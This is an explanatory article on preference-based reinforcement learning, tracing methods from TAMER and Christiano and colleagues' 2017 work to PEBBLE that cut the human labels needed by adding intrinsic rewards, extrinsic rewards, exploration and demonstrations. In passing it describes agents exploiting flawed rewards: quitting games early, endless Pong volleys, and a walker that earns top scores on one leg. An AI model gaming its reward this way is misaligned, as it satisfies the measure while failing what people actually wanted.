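# Using intrinsic rewards, extrinsic rewards and unsupervised skill learning to reduce the human labels that preference learning needs

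## Learning from comparisons, and three ways to need fewer of them

Preference learning trains an AI system on human judgements about which of two behaviours is better. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot, or reads two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. The system uses many such choices to learn what the person wants. Researchers usually call this method preference-based reinforcement learning in robotics and games, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the two terms overlap and that authors often use them interchangeably.

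Learning from comparisons is appealing because people can recognise good behaviour that they could neither write down as code nor demonstrate. But each answered comparison, or label, takes a few seconds of somebody's attention, and *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the number usually needed at hundreds to thousands. One line of research tries to reduce that number by having the system also learn from rewards it computes for itself, rewards that the environment or a designer supplies, or behaviours it practises before anyone gives it labels.

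All of this builds on reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each step an agent observes the state of its environment (for a walking robot, its joint angles and speeds), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions using a policy, usually a neural network, which training adjusts to increase the total reward over time. The algorithm works the same way wherever the reward comes from, but somebody has to supply it, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot scrambling an egg, whose reward must be a function of its sensor readings, though it is not clear which function. A rough guess is risky because the agent will maximise whatever reward the designer wrote. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early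 to avoid negative rewards.

### The loop

Preference learning replaces the hand-written reward with a learned one. Christiano and colleagues gave the procedure the form that most later work keeps. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to collect more reward. The rewards come from a reward model, a network that gives each state and action a score.
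2. The system cuts pairs of segments out of the agent's recent experience and shows each pair to a person as clips one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says that the two cannot be compared, in which case the system drops the pair.
3. The system refits the reward model to all the answers so far, and the new scores go back to the agent.

The agent keeps training without waiting for the person's answers, and it never sees a true reward. With 700 labels, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. On Atari games, Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human labels per game and got more mixed results. The contractors averaged three to five seconds per query, so an experiment used between half an hour and five hours of human time. The most telling result came from a task with no true reward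 to compare with, in which a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries answered in under an hour.

### From choices to scores

A comparison gives an order and no amounts, whereas the agent needs a number at every step. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments and $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ for the reward model's score at step $t$. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment is

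$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Only the difference between the two sums matters, as in the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss over the set $\mathcal D$ of labelled pairs,

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{\mathcal D}\left[\mu_1\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+\mu_2\log P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\right]$$

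where $\mu_1=1$ and $\mu_2=0$ if the person chose the first segment, the reverse if they chose the second, and both are 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the scores in the first clip sum to 2.0 and those in the second to 1.0. The exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the model gives the first clip a probability of 7.39/10.11, or 0.73, of being chosen. If the person chooses it, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If they choose the other, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training adjusts the difference between the two sums in proportion to the gap between prediction and label, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the less expected choice produces an adjustment almost three times as large.

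Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so that a single mistaken label doesn't produce an enormous loss. They also trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the labels. The average of the models' predictions serves as the reward, and the disagreement between them roughly measures how uncertain the reward still is given the labels so far.

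### Why labels run short

An untrained policy moves more or less at random, so in the first query a person has to say which of two clips of a robot twitching on the floor shows better walking. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) starts from the problem that these early clips cover few states, show nothing coherent, and are hard to judge.

Later queries have a different problem, because the model can already predict many of the answers. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and a predictable choice carries far less. If the summed scores are 5.0 and 0, the model already puts 99.3% on the first clip, so the expected answer produces a loss of 0.007 and changes the model almost not at all. One option is to ask about the pairs where the prediction is closest to 50:50. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that, under the Bradley–Terry model, these pairs have the most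 similar returns and are therefore the hardest for a person to compare. Disagreement within the ensemble is a better guide in principle, since it tracks what more labels could resolve. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three copies disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. Any selection rule of this kind can also choose only from behaviour that the agent has already produced.

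Longer clips help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues found that they were more informative per clip but less so per frame. When clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at.

As the agent improves, it also reaches states that nobody has judged. The reward model can only extrapolate to these states, but the agent will pursue high scores there whether or not they are accurate. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the labels at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. Labelling therefore has to continue throughout training, though it can become less frequent. In their schedule, the rate of queries halved each time the number of elapsed steps doubled.

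### Two different costs

Feedback efficiency is how few labels a method needs to reach a given level of performance, and sample efficiency is how few steps in the environment it needs. *UBP2* (2026), a preference-learning method that plans with a learned model of its environment, treats the scarcity of human answers and the impracticality of long trial and error in risky settings as separate problems. Many papers blur the distinction. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses "sample efficiency" when the bottleneck it describes is the number of human queries. To tell whether a method saves labels, readers therefore have to check what the experiment held fixed.

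Steps in simulation are cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run with 5,000 labels cost about $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage and about $25 in computing. They concluded that further savings on labels would soon bring diminishing returns. The estimate holds for unskilled judgements about simple games, but it is little guide to the costs of tasks that need expert judgement or of robots that wear out.

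The choice of learning algorithm affects how many training steps and how many human labels are needed. An on-policy algorithm trains only on experience from the current policy. An off-policy algorithm stores past experience in a replay buffer and reuses it, which takes fewer steps but tends to be less stable. In preference learning, each stored step also carries the reward that the model gave it at the time, which becomes outdated whenever the reward model changes. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms partly for this reason. PEBBLE made off-policy learning workable by recomputing every stored reward after each update of the reward model. This also helps the labeller, because an agent that learns faster from the same reward model has better clips to show in the next round of questions.

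### Where the other learning can come from

An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own experience or uncertainty, without reference to any task. It might be a bonus for reaching states the agent has rarely visited, or for transitions it predicts badly. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to experiments around 1950 in which monkeys solved puzzles without any outside incentive. Intrinsic rewards help preference learning indirectly, because exploration gives the agent more informative clips to show people, so fewer labels are needed. For example, an agent that has explored can show a person one clip of a robot rolling over and another of it balancing briefly on two legs, and the person's choice reveals something about what they want. This saves labels only if the agent finds behaviour relevant to the task, and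 most novelty in a large environment is irrelevant.

An extrinsic reward comes from the environment or from a designer: points in a game, a penalty for distance from a target, a test that a program passes or fails. Yu and colleagues also file rewards learned from human preferences under this heading. The narrower sense is more useful here, because the question is how much a reward that exists before any labelling can save. Where an agent receives both kinds, a common recipe is a weighted sum,

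$$r=\lambda r_{\text{int}}+(1-\lambda)r_{\text{ext}},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

with $\lambda$ setting how much the agent explores for its own sake. An extrinsic reward saves labels by supplying part of the answer in advance. If a designer's formula already says that the gripper should approach the object, people need only correct what the formula gets wrong. Cao and colleagues add that such a reward makes the early clips easier to judge, because the agent is at least attempting the task. Most extrinsic rewards are proxies, though, which only approximate what people want. A bad proxy costs labels, since people then spend their answers undoing it.

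Unsupervised skill learning uses intrinsic reward alone to teach an agent many distinct behaviours. The policy receives a code $z$ along with the state, and each value of the code selects a skill. The usual intrinsic reward is high when an observer could tell from the agent's trajectory which code it was following, so different codes must produce visibly different behaviour. One might make the robot run forwards, and another might make it spin. Preference learning can then choose among a smaller set of behaviours. In an idealised case, with 16 skills and a person who never errs, a knockout tournament finds the favourite in 15 comparisons. Training a reward model to score every possible movement takes far more. But the tournament can only return one of the 16 skills, and none of them may be what the person wanted, because training rewards them only for being distinct.

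### Counting labels with a program

Testing any of these ideas takes many training runs, and using human labels for all of them is slow and expensive. Most experiments therefore use a scripted teacher, a program that answers each query from a true reward hidden from the agent. The simplest version adds up the true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the higher sum. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a standard benchmark, with variants that answer noisily, make mistakes, declare ties, skip queries in which neither segment shows the desired behaviour, or give more weight to the end of a segment. The benchmark scores an agent by dividing its return under the hidden reward by the return of an agent trained directly on that reward, and it measures feedback efficiency by comparing this ratio under different label budgets.

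Most of the tasks come from two suites. The DeepMind Control Suite covers locomotion, with simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker and a quadruped learning to walk. Meta-World covers manipulation, with a simulated seven-jointed arm that presses a button, opens a drawer or sweeps a puck into a hole, and is scored on how often it succeeds. In B-Pref, the agent receives exact positions and speeds instead of camera images, and the hidden reward is dense, meaning it gives graded credit for progress as well as for finishing.

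The labels saved in this setting come from a program, not a person. The evidence suggests that the human time such a saving represents varies. Christiano and colleagues compared human and scripted labels and found that, on the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. On most Atari games, a set of human labels often worked about as well as a scripted set 40% smaller. They suspected that this gap came from labelling errors, disagreement between contractors, and uneven working hours that bunched the labels around a few stages of training. On one robotics task people did much better than the program, apparently because their instructions asked them to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to help.

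The plain scripted teacher also removes some of the difficulty that the methods are meant to address. It can correctly rank two clips of a twitching robot whose rewards differ only in the second decimal place, where a person would see no reason to prefer either. Tests with such a teacher may therefore understate how much a human labeller gains from better early clips, even while they overstate how much can be learned from each label. The teacher's single hidden reward also cannot represent conflicting preferences. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) relies on a scripted teacher for all its main experiments. It also reports a test on crowd-sourced human labels, and suggests that these may mix several conflicting preferences, which its algorithms struggle to capture.

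The number of queries is a poor measure of the time they take. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) reports a car-racing study with real users, who were needed because the game's true reward did not apply to clips from the learned simulator. A preference took about 7.1 seconds, and a simple label on a single moment of driving ("good", "unsafe" or "neutral") took about 1.7. The best agent trained on plain preferences needed 500 queries, while the best one trained on simple labels needed 2,205, more than four times as many. The total times were nearly equal, at 59 and 61 minutes respectively, though the agent trained on preferences drove better. An older method in the same study took more than three minutes to compute each clip for the person to judge. Its best model needed 75 clips, which meant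 about four hours of waiting that a label count would leave out.

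## 2009–2018: Early combinations of human feedback with other signals

In 2009, people who trained agents with human feedback mostly wanted to reduce the agents' trial and error rather than the number of labels. A car can't crash a thousand times while it learns to drive, and a few minutes of somebody's attention seemed minor by comparison. Over the next nine years, agents moved on to simulated tasks that took millions of steps, and human answers became the bottleneck, so saving labels became more important. The agents of this period were small and their scores are outdated, but several later ways of saving labels first appeared in these years, though the experiment that introduced one of them could hardly have shown whether it worked.

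### Approval first, reward later

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it has just done and another to disapprove. A model $\hat H(s,a)$ learns to predict this signal for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future rewards as a reinforcement learner would, because Knox and Stone assumed that trainers already consider the long-term consequences when they press a key.

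Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by giving them feedback. By the third game, the agents cleared 66 lines on average, while four competing methods that learned from the game's own score cleared at most five. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. After thousands of games, two of the competing methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

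Human approval gave a fast start and a low ceiling, and the environment's reward gave the opposite. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get the best of both. Their test task was Mountain Car, in which a weak car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to climb one, losing a point at every step. They took two models of human approval from earlier training sessions (a typical one and the best of 19), froze them, and tried eight ways of passing them on to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. The most effective way used the human model only when choosing an action:

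$$a=\arg\max_a\left[Q(s,a)+w\,\hat H(s,a)\right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow from action $a$, learned from the environment's reward. The weight $w$ shrank by 2% after each episode (one attempt at the task), so after 100 episodes only 13% of it remained. The trainer's feedback therefore guided the agent early on, and its influence faded before its errors could limit the agent's performance. Adding $\hat H$ to the reward with the same fading weight also worked. Giving $\hat H$ to the agent as an extra input did worse than leaving it out.

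Several combinations ended up performing better than either the human model or the reinforcement learner alone, even when the plain reinforcement learner trained for twice as long. But Knox and Stone tested only one easy task and reported each method at its best setting. They measured how many environment steps the human feedback saved. They never varied the amount of feedback, so they didn't test how much of it the environment's reward could replace.

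### Rankings for robots that nobody can demonstrate

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarms of small robots with little human effort. A designer knows what the swarm should do but not what each robot should do, and so can neither write a reward nor demonstrate the behaviour. The designer can still rank what the robots do, and the researchers aimed to need only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. The robot shows a complete run, the designer ranks it against earlier runs, and the robot fits a scoring function to the rankings. The robot then tries out new policies by itself and shows the designer only the most promising one.

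Part of the saving came from experience that nobody had labelled. The robot grouped its raw sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each run by the share of time it spent in each cluster. The rankings then only had to teach it what each cluster was worth. When Akrour and colleagues fitted the scores to the weights of the robot's neural network instead, it learned very little. The rule for choosing the next run also included a bonus for novelty:

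$$F(\mu)=J(\mu)+\alpha\,E(\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the description of a run, $J$ is its score according to the rankings so far, and $E$ is its difference from the most similar run already shown. The weight $\alpha$ rose or fell with the robot's recent success. This is an early case of an intrinsic reward added to a learned one.

In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after showing the expert an average of 39 runs, compared with 140 when the expert saw every candidate. Novelty alone did worse than both of these methods, although on a four-by-four grid it had found the best behaviour sooner than the full method.

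Akrour and colleagues had also noticed that randomly initialised robots rarely do anything interesting enough to rank. They therefore chose a first run with high entropy, meaning that the robot spread its time evenly over many clusters, and a second run as different from the first as possible. In the maze, this made no difference after the first few rankings. But the expert there was a program that compared how close each run came to the goal, or how soon it got there, and declared a tie only when the gap was small. Such a program can easily rank dull runs, so the test is weak evidence about whether the idea would help a person.

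A year later the same group worked on choosing better questions. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, considered all the scoring functions that agreed with the rankings so far. For each candidate run $u$, their algorithm approximates

$$\mathbb E_{w}\left[\max\left(\langle w,u\rangle,\langle w,u^{*}\rangle\right)\right]$$

where $w$ is one of those scoring functions, $u^*$ is the best run so far, and $\langle w,u\rangle$ is the score that $w$ gives to $u$. The expert sees the candidate with the highest value. The rule favours runs that might turn out much better than the current best, and it gives no credit to a run whose score is uncertain but sure to be poor. With a simulated expert, about 15 rankings were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer-dosing task.

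In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli learned policies from preferences between pairs of short runs that began in the same state. On four benchmark problems, actively choosing which pairs to ask about could be substantially more efficient than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues later pointed out that the answers in those tests came from the same statistical model that the algorithm assumed, so the tests did not show whether it would work with real people. Many methods of the time also relied on a model of how the environment responds to actions, which is often unavailable and hard to learn.

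### Seeing the reward only some of the time

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who went on to lead the 2017 work on human preferences, described a more general form of the problem, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent has to earn as much reward as possible on every episode but sees the reward on only some of them. A good learner would use the rewarded episodes to estimate the missing rewards, and all of the episodes to learn how the environment works. An agent that ignored the episodes without visible rewards would waste most of its experience.

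*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that Christiano co-wrote, placed the idea under "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising a system when people can check only a small part of what it does. It described an effective method as a possible "strong first step" towards solving that problem. It suggested starting experiments with very simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. If learning needed few enough rewards, a person could then supply them directly. The term has since changed meaning, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines it as supervising models whose knowledge or capabilities exceed the supervisor's, a problem that more labelling time would not solve.

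### Labels on less than 1% of the experience

The 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues come close to this setting, with comparisons in place of rewards. On Atari, 5,500 answers about pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of 50 million steps (0.55%), or about five hours of play out of more than 900. The reward model supplied the reward for the rest, but it learned only from the labelled clips, so the other 99% of the experience trained the policy without improving the reward model.

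On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 1,400 scripted labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward function guides the agent better because it assigns reward to any behaviour that usually comes before success. The results with human labels are less reliable than those with scripted labels, because each comes from a single run and one of the researchers did the labelling on two of the robotics tasks. A quarter of the robotics labels, 175 out of 700, were for clips of an untrained agent.

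Results varied more across the seven Atari games. With 3,300 scripted labels, the agent matched or nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong. It got near that level more slowly on Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never did on Space Invaders and Breakout. With human labels, it did not get past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

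In Enduro, a car-racing game, however, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random has great trouble overtaking other cars, so it learned little even from the true reward. The human labellers tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, which made up for the poor exploration.

Christiano and colleagues chose queries by how much the ensemble disagreed about them. They called this a crude approximation to estimating how useful each answer would be. Akrour and colleagues had approximated something similar on much smaller problems. The follow-up work on Atari found that selecting queries by disagreement did no better than random selection and that the ensemble slowed updates to the reward model, so it dropped the ensemble.

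*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), which presents a method for learning rewards from imperfect demonstrations, objected that the 2017 method needed thousands of labels and constant human supervision.

### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) argued in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that preference learning needs many labels for two reasons. Random exploration produces clips so similar that a person's choices between them convey little, and preferences provide only a few hundred bits per hour in any case. They therefore added recordings of an expert game tester playing three to nine episodes of each game.

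The agent first learns to imitate the tester. A person then compares clips of this imitation, so even the first queries show something like competent play. These comparisons train the reward model. The usual loop then begins, with the demonstrations kept permanently in the replay buffer. An extra term in the training loss pushes the agent to value the tester's action above the alternatives.

One variant also creates labels without more human answers, by pairing each clip from the first round of queries with a random clip from the demonstrations and recording the demonstration clip as better. This yields 1,500 labels from 500 answered queries.

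The experiments covered nine games, including three chosen because they are hard to explore. They used 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 or 6,800 labels, mostly from a scripted teacher. The table gives average scores with 6,800 labels. The last column also includes the free labels.

| Game | Tester | Preferences only | Preferences and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
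| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |

Demonstrations mattered most where exploration was hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none, and the teacher can only rate the two clips as equal. Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in these games with any number of labels tested. In Q\*bert, the agent with demonstrations did better with the fewest labels tested than the agent without them did with six times as many. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that, across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance.

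On most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference. On Enduro they lowered performance, because the tester drove poorly and the demonstrations kept pulling the agent back towards the tester's play. Imitation alone was usually worse than imitation combined with preferences. The exception was Private Eye, where preferences damaged what the agent had learned by imitation unless the free labels were included.

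Human labellers could not replace the demonstrations. They had helped a struggling agent in Enduro in 2017, but in these experiments their attempts to encourage exploration backfired. They favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising, and the agent trained on the resulting reward got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge they also marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. Between 5% and 10% of their labels were mistakes, which did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

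Ibarz and colleagues also tried to train the reward model on the unlabelled frames the agent saw, using a leading semi-supervised technique from image recognition. This hardly reduced the number of labels needed and made training less stable. They could not tell whether the technique was a poor match for Atari's graphics or whether reward learning itself was the difficulty.

Demonstrations took less human time than labels. The recordings for Montezuma's Revenge last about 20 minutes, and those for Q\*bert, the longest, last about 84. Providing 6,800 labels takes nine hours at the rate of 750 per hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. Even a fifth of the recordings, typically one episode, brought a significant improvement.

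Adding demonstrations meant finding someone who could play the game well, whereas the contractors who labelled clips only had to judge what happened in them. In Breakout, the demonstrator never used the trick of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks, and labels that ranked the demonstrator's play above the agent's made the agent worse. For some tasks, such as the one-legged robot's backflips, there is no demonstrator. From 2021, researchers used the agent's own exploration to get varied early clips without an expert.

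## 2021: Exploring before the first question

Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE replaced the expert demonstrations that Ibarz and colleagues had used with a short period in which the agent explores on its own, so that the first clips would show varied, coherent behaviour. Akrour and colleagues had tried a small version of this in 2011, when they chose a high-entropy first run for the designer to rank, but it made little difference. PEBBLE applied the idea to neural networks and harder simulated robots, and combined it with reuse of old experience. Many later methods start from this combination, so it matters how much of the reduction in labels comes from exploration and how much from reuse.

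### The algorithm

PEBBLE has an opening phase (step 1) and then a loop (steps 2 to 5).

1. For 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes, the agent receives only an intrinsic reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Nobody labels anything.
2. The algorithm draws a large batch of segment pairs from the stored experience. It shows the teacher the pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50:50.
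3. It refits the reward model to all the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model is an ensemble of three small networks whose outputs lie between −1 and 1.
4. It recomputes the reward of every stored step with the updated model.
5. The agent goes back to acting in its environment, and trains on old and new experience together until the next round of questions.

In the locomotion tasks, the teacher answered a round of questions every 20,000 steps. With a budget of 1,400 labels, each round had 140 questions on the two easier tasks and 70 on the hardest. Only the first round drew entirely on the exploration phase, so 5% to 10% of the labels went to clips of a purely exploring agent. Christiano and colleagues had used a quarter of their robotics labels on clips of an untrained agent.

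The learning algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy method. It trains a network, the Q-function, to estimate the total reward that will follow from an action, and trains the policy to choose actions with high estimates. SAC also rewards unpredictable actions, but this can't replace the exploration phase, because a robot lying on the floor can twitch unpredictably without ever getting up. The exploration reward depends on the states the robot reaches, so twitching in the same position soon earns very little.

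### A reward for distance

The exploration phase aims to maximise state entropy,

$$\mathcal H(s)=-\mathbb E_{s\sim p}\left[\log p(s)\right]$$

where $p(s)$ is the density of the agent's visits around state $s$. The entropy is high when the visits are spread thinly over many states. The agent doesn't know $p$, and estimating a density over dozens of joint angles and speeds is difficult, so PEBBLE uses a shortcut based on nearest neighbours.

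Take a stored state $s_i$ and draw a ball around it that is just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the $N$ stored states. Call the radius $R_i$. The ball holds about $k$ of the $N$ states, and in $q$ dimensions its volume is $c_qR_i^q$, where $c_q$ is a constant. The density near $s_i$ is the share of states in the ball divided by its volume:

$$\hat p(s_i)\approx\frac{k}{N\,c_q\,R_i^{\,q}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad-\log\hat p(s_i)\approx q\log R_i+\log\frac{N c_q}{k}$$

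Averaging the second expression over all the stored states gives an estimate of the entropy, apart from a small correction that depends only on $k$. The second term is the same wherever the agent goes, and $q$ is fixed. The agent can therefore raise the estimate only by raising the average of $\log R_i$. PEBBLE gives each state its own contribution to that average as a reward:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{k}\rVert$$

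Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ among all the states in the replay buffer. PEBBLE also divides the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation to keep its scale steady.

Suppose the agent has visited four states on a line, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5, and $k=1$. The states at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 are each 0.1 from their nearest neighbour, so the reward for each is ln 0.1, or about −2.30. The state at 5 is 4.8 from its nearest neighbour, so its reward is ln 4.8, or about 1.57, and the policy learns to go towards 5.

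The reward for going there drops once the agent has also visited 5.1, because the two outliers are then only 0.1 apart and each earns −2.30 like the rest. A larger $k$ makes the reward last longer. With $k=2$, the state at 5 still earns 1.57 after the visit to 5.1, because its second-nearest neighbour is the state at 0.2. The logarithm limits the reward for extreme distances, since increasing the distance from 0.1 to 1 adds as much reward as increasing it from 1 to 10.

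### Relabelling

SAC trains the Q-function to match the stored reward plus the estimated value of the next state, so a stored reward from an earlier version of the reward model leads directly to a wrong Q-value estimate.

Suppose the reward model first gives a stumble a score of 0.4, then lowers it to −0.2 after training on more labels. Without relabelling, copies of the stumble already in the buffer keep the score of 0.4 and continue to train the policy to stumble, even as new copies train it to stop. Relabelling runs the new model over the whole buffer and replaces the stumble's old scores with −0.2. This takes some computation but no additional human labels.

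It also makes the exploration phase more useful. Those 10,000 steps enter the buffer with novelty rewards unrelated to the task. After the first round of questions, relabelling replaces these rewards with the reward model's scores, and the steps become ordinary training data. An on-policy algorithm has to discard the steps and can keep only the policy that produced them.

### Results with a scripted teacher

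Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their version of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method. Preference PPO uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more modern on-policy algorithm than the ones the 2017 method used. A scripted teacher answered the queries, and each result is the average of ten runs.

On three locomotion tasks, in which the simulated robots Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped learn to run or walk, PEBBLE was trained with 400, 700 or 1,400 labels and Preference PPO with 1,400 or 2,100. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward, while Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100. The learning curves count PEBBLE's exploration steps as part of its training.

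PEBBLE also matched SAC with the true reward on six manipulation tasks from Meta-World, and it beat Preference PPO on all of them. These tasks had much larger label budgets than the locomotion tasks, with 2,500 to 10,000 labels for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping a puck into a hole. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues recorded, 1,400 labels take one to two hours, and 50,000 take 42 to 69 hours. One person could therefore provide the labels for a locomotion task in an afternoon, but not for the hardest manipulation tasks.

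### How much of the gain comes from exploring

The comparison with Preference PPO can't settle this, because the two methods differ in three ways. PEBBLE explores first, learns off-policy with relabelling, and selects queries by how uncertain the prediction is, whereas Preference PPO selects them by disagreement within the ensemble. Any of these differences could account for the gap. Lee and colleagues measured each method against its own learning algorithm with the true reward, which allows for SAC and PPO reaching different levels but doesn't show which of PEBBLE's changes helped.

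Three other comparisons are more informative. The second row comes from B-Pref, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues published later the same year.

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference PPO with and without exploration | Exploration only | Exploration helps on Quadruped and Walker |
| PEBBLE against Preference PPO, both with exploration and disagreement-based queries | Off-policy learning with relabelling | PEBBLE wins in most environments, by most on manipulation |
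| PEBBLE on Quadruped with 1,400 labels, adding one part at a time | Relabelling, then exploration | Relabelling helps significantly, and exploration adds a further gain in speed and final performance |

The first row gives the clearest evidence that exploration helps, since PPO can't reuse the exploration data and nothing else changes. The second row shows that PEBBLE keeps much of its advantage when Preference PPO explores too. Preference PPO performed worse even though it explored for 32,000 steps and PEBBLE for only 10,000. The third row suggests that relabelling is what makes off-policy learning work with a changing reward model, and that exploration improves it further.

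None of these comparisons measures how many labels exploration saves. The Quadruped test gives every version the same 1,400 labels and compares their performance. Measuring the saving would require running PEBBLE with and without exploration at several label budgets, to see how many more labels it needs without exploration to reach the same performance. Exploration probably matters more at small budgets, where the first round is a larger share of the total, but the test used the largest locomotion budget.

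They also do not show why exploration helps. Lee and colleagues think varied clips lead the teacher to give more useful answers, which produce a better reward model. But the agent also starts the main phase with a policy that can already move about and a buffer of varied experience, which would help with any reward. Showing the teacher the exploratory clips, then restarting with an untrained policy and an empty buffer, would separate the two effects.

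Query selection seems to matter least. On Quadruped, uncertainty-based selection beat random selection, but it made no difference on Walker and Cheetah or on the easier manipulation tasks. The agent also learned more on Quadruped from labels for longer clips than from labels for single steps, probably because longer clips gave the reward model more context.

### Tests with people

The researchers did the labelling themselves in a smaller set of experiments, three of them on behaviours for which the benchmarks have no reward. They compared one-second clips and spent at most an hour on each behaviour. They used 50 queries each to teach a cart to swing a pole in circles and a one-legged robot to do a backflip, and 200 to teach the quadruped to wave a front leg. They could also choose which leg it waved or which way the pole swung, so the agent was following the labels, not just repeating something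 it had found by chance while exploring.

The 50 queries used for PEBBLE's backflip can't be compared directly with the 900 that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, because the set-ups differed and nobody scored the flips on a common scale. Lee and colleagues also ran no version without exploration in these tests, and they knew the method well enough to judge which answers would help it. The results show that PEBBLE works with human answers, but they are weak evidence of how many labels exploration saves for an ordinary user.

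The fourth human test addressed a fault in the benchmark's hand-written reward. A two-legged walker trained on that reward got top scores while walking on only one leg. After training with 200 human labels, it walked on both. A scripted teacher could not have corrected this, because its answers come from the same faulty reward.

### Novel states and useful states

This kind of exploration rewards numerical distance between states, which isn't how people judge behaviour. A quadruped that flails its legs at high speed covers a lot of state space, because the state includes the speed of every joint. A robot arm can wave through thousands of positions around a drawer without touching the handle. The distance also depends on the units, so if one sensor's readings range over hundreds and another's over tenths, the first dominates. The resulting clips would be varied, but a person who wants the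 drawer open would have no reason to prefer one to another.

The main reply is that exploration only has to produce clips that differ in ways the teacher cares about, because the labels can then guide the robot to the right behaviour. This seems plausible for walking, since a robot that has tried many postures will have stood up in some of them. It is less convincing for manipulation. The large label budgets on those tasks fit the objection, though the random starting positions and the short, ten-step clips could also explain them.

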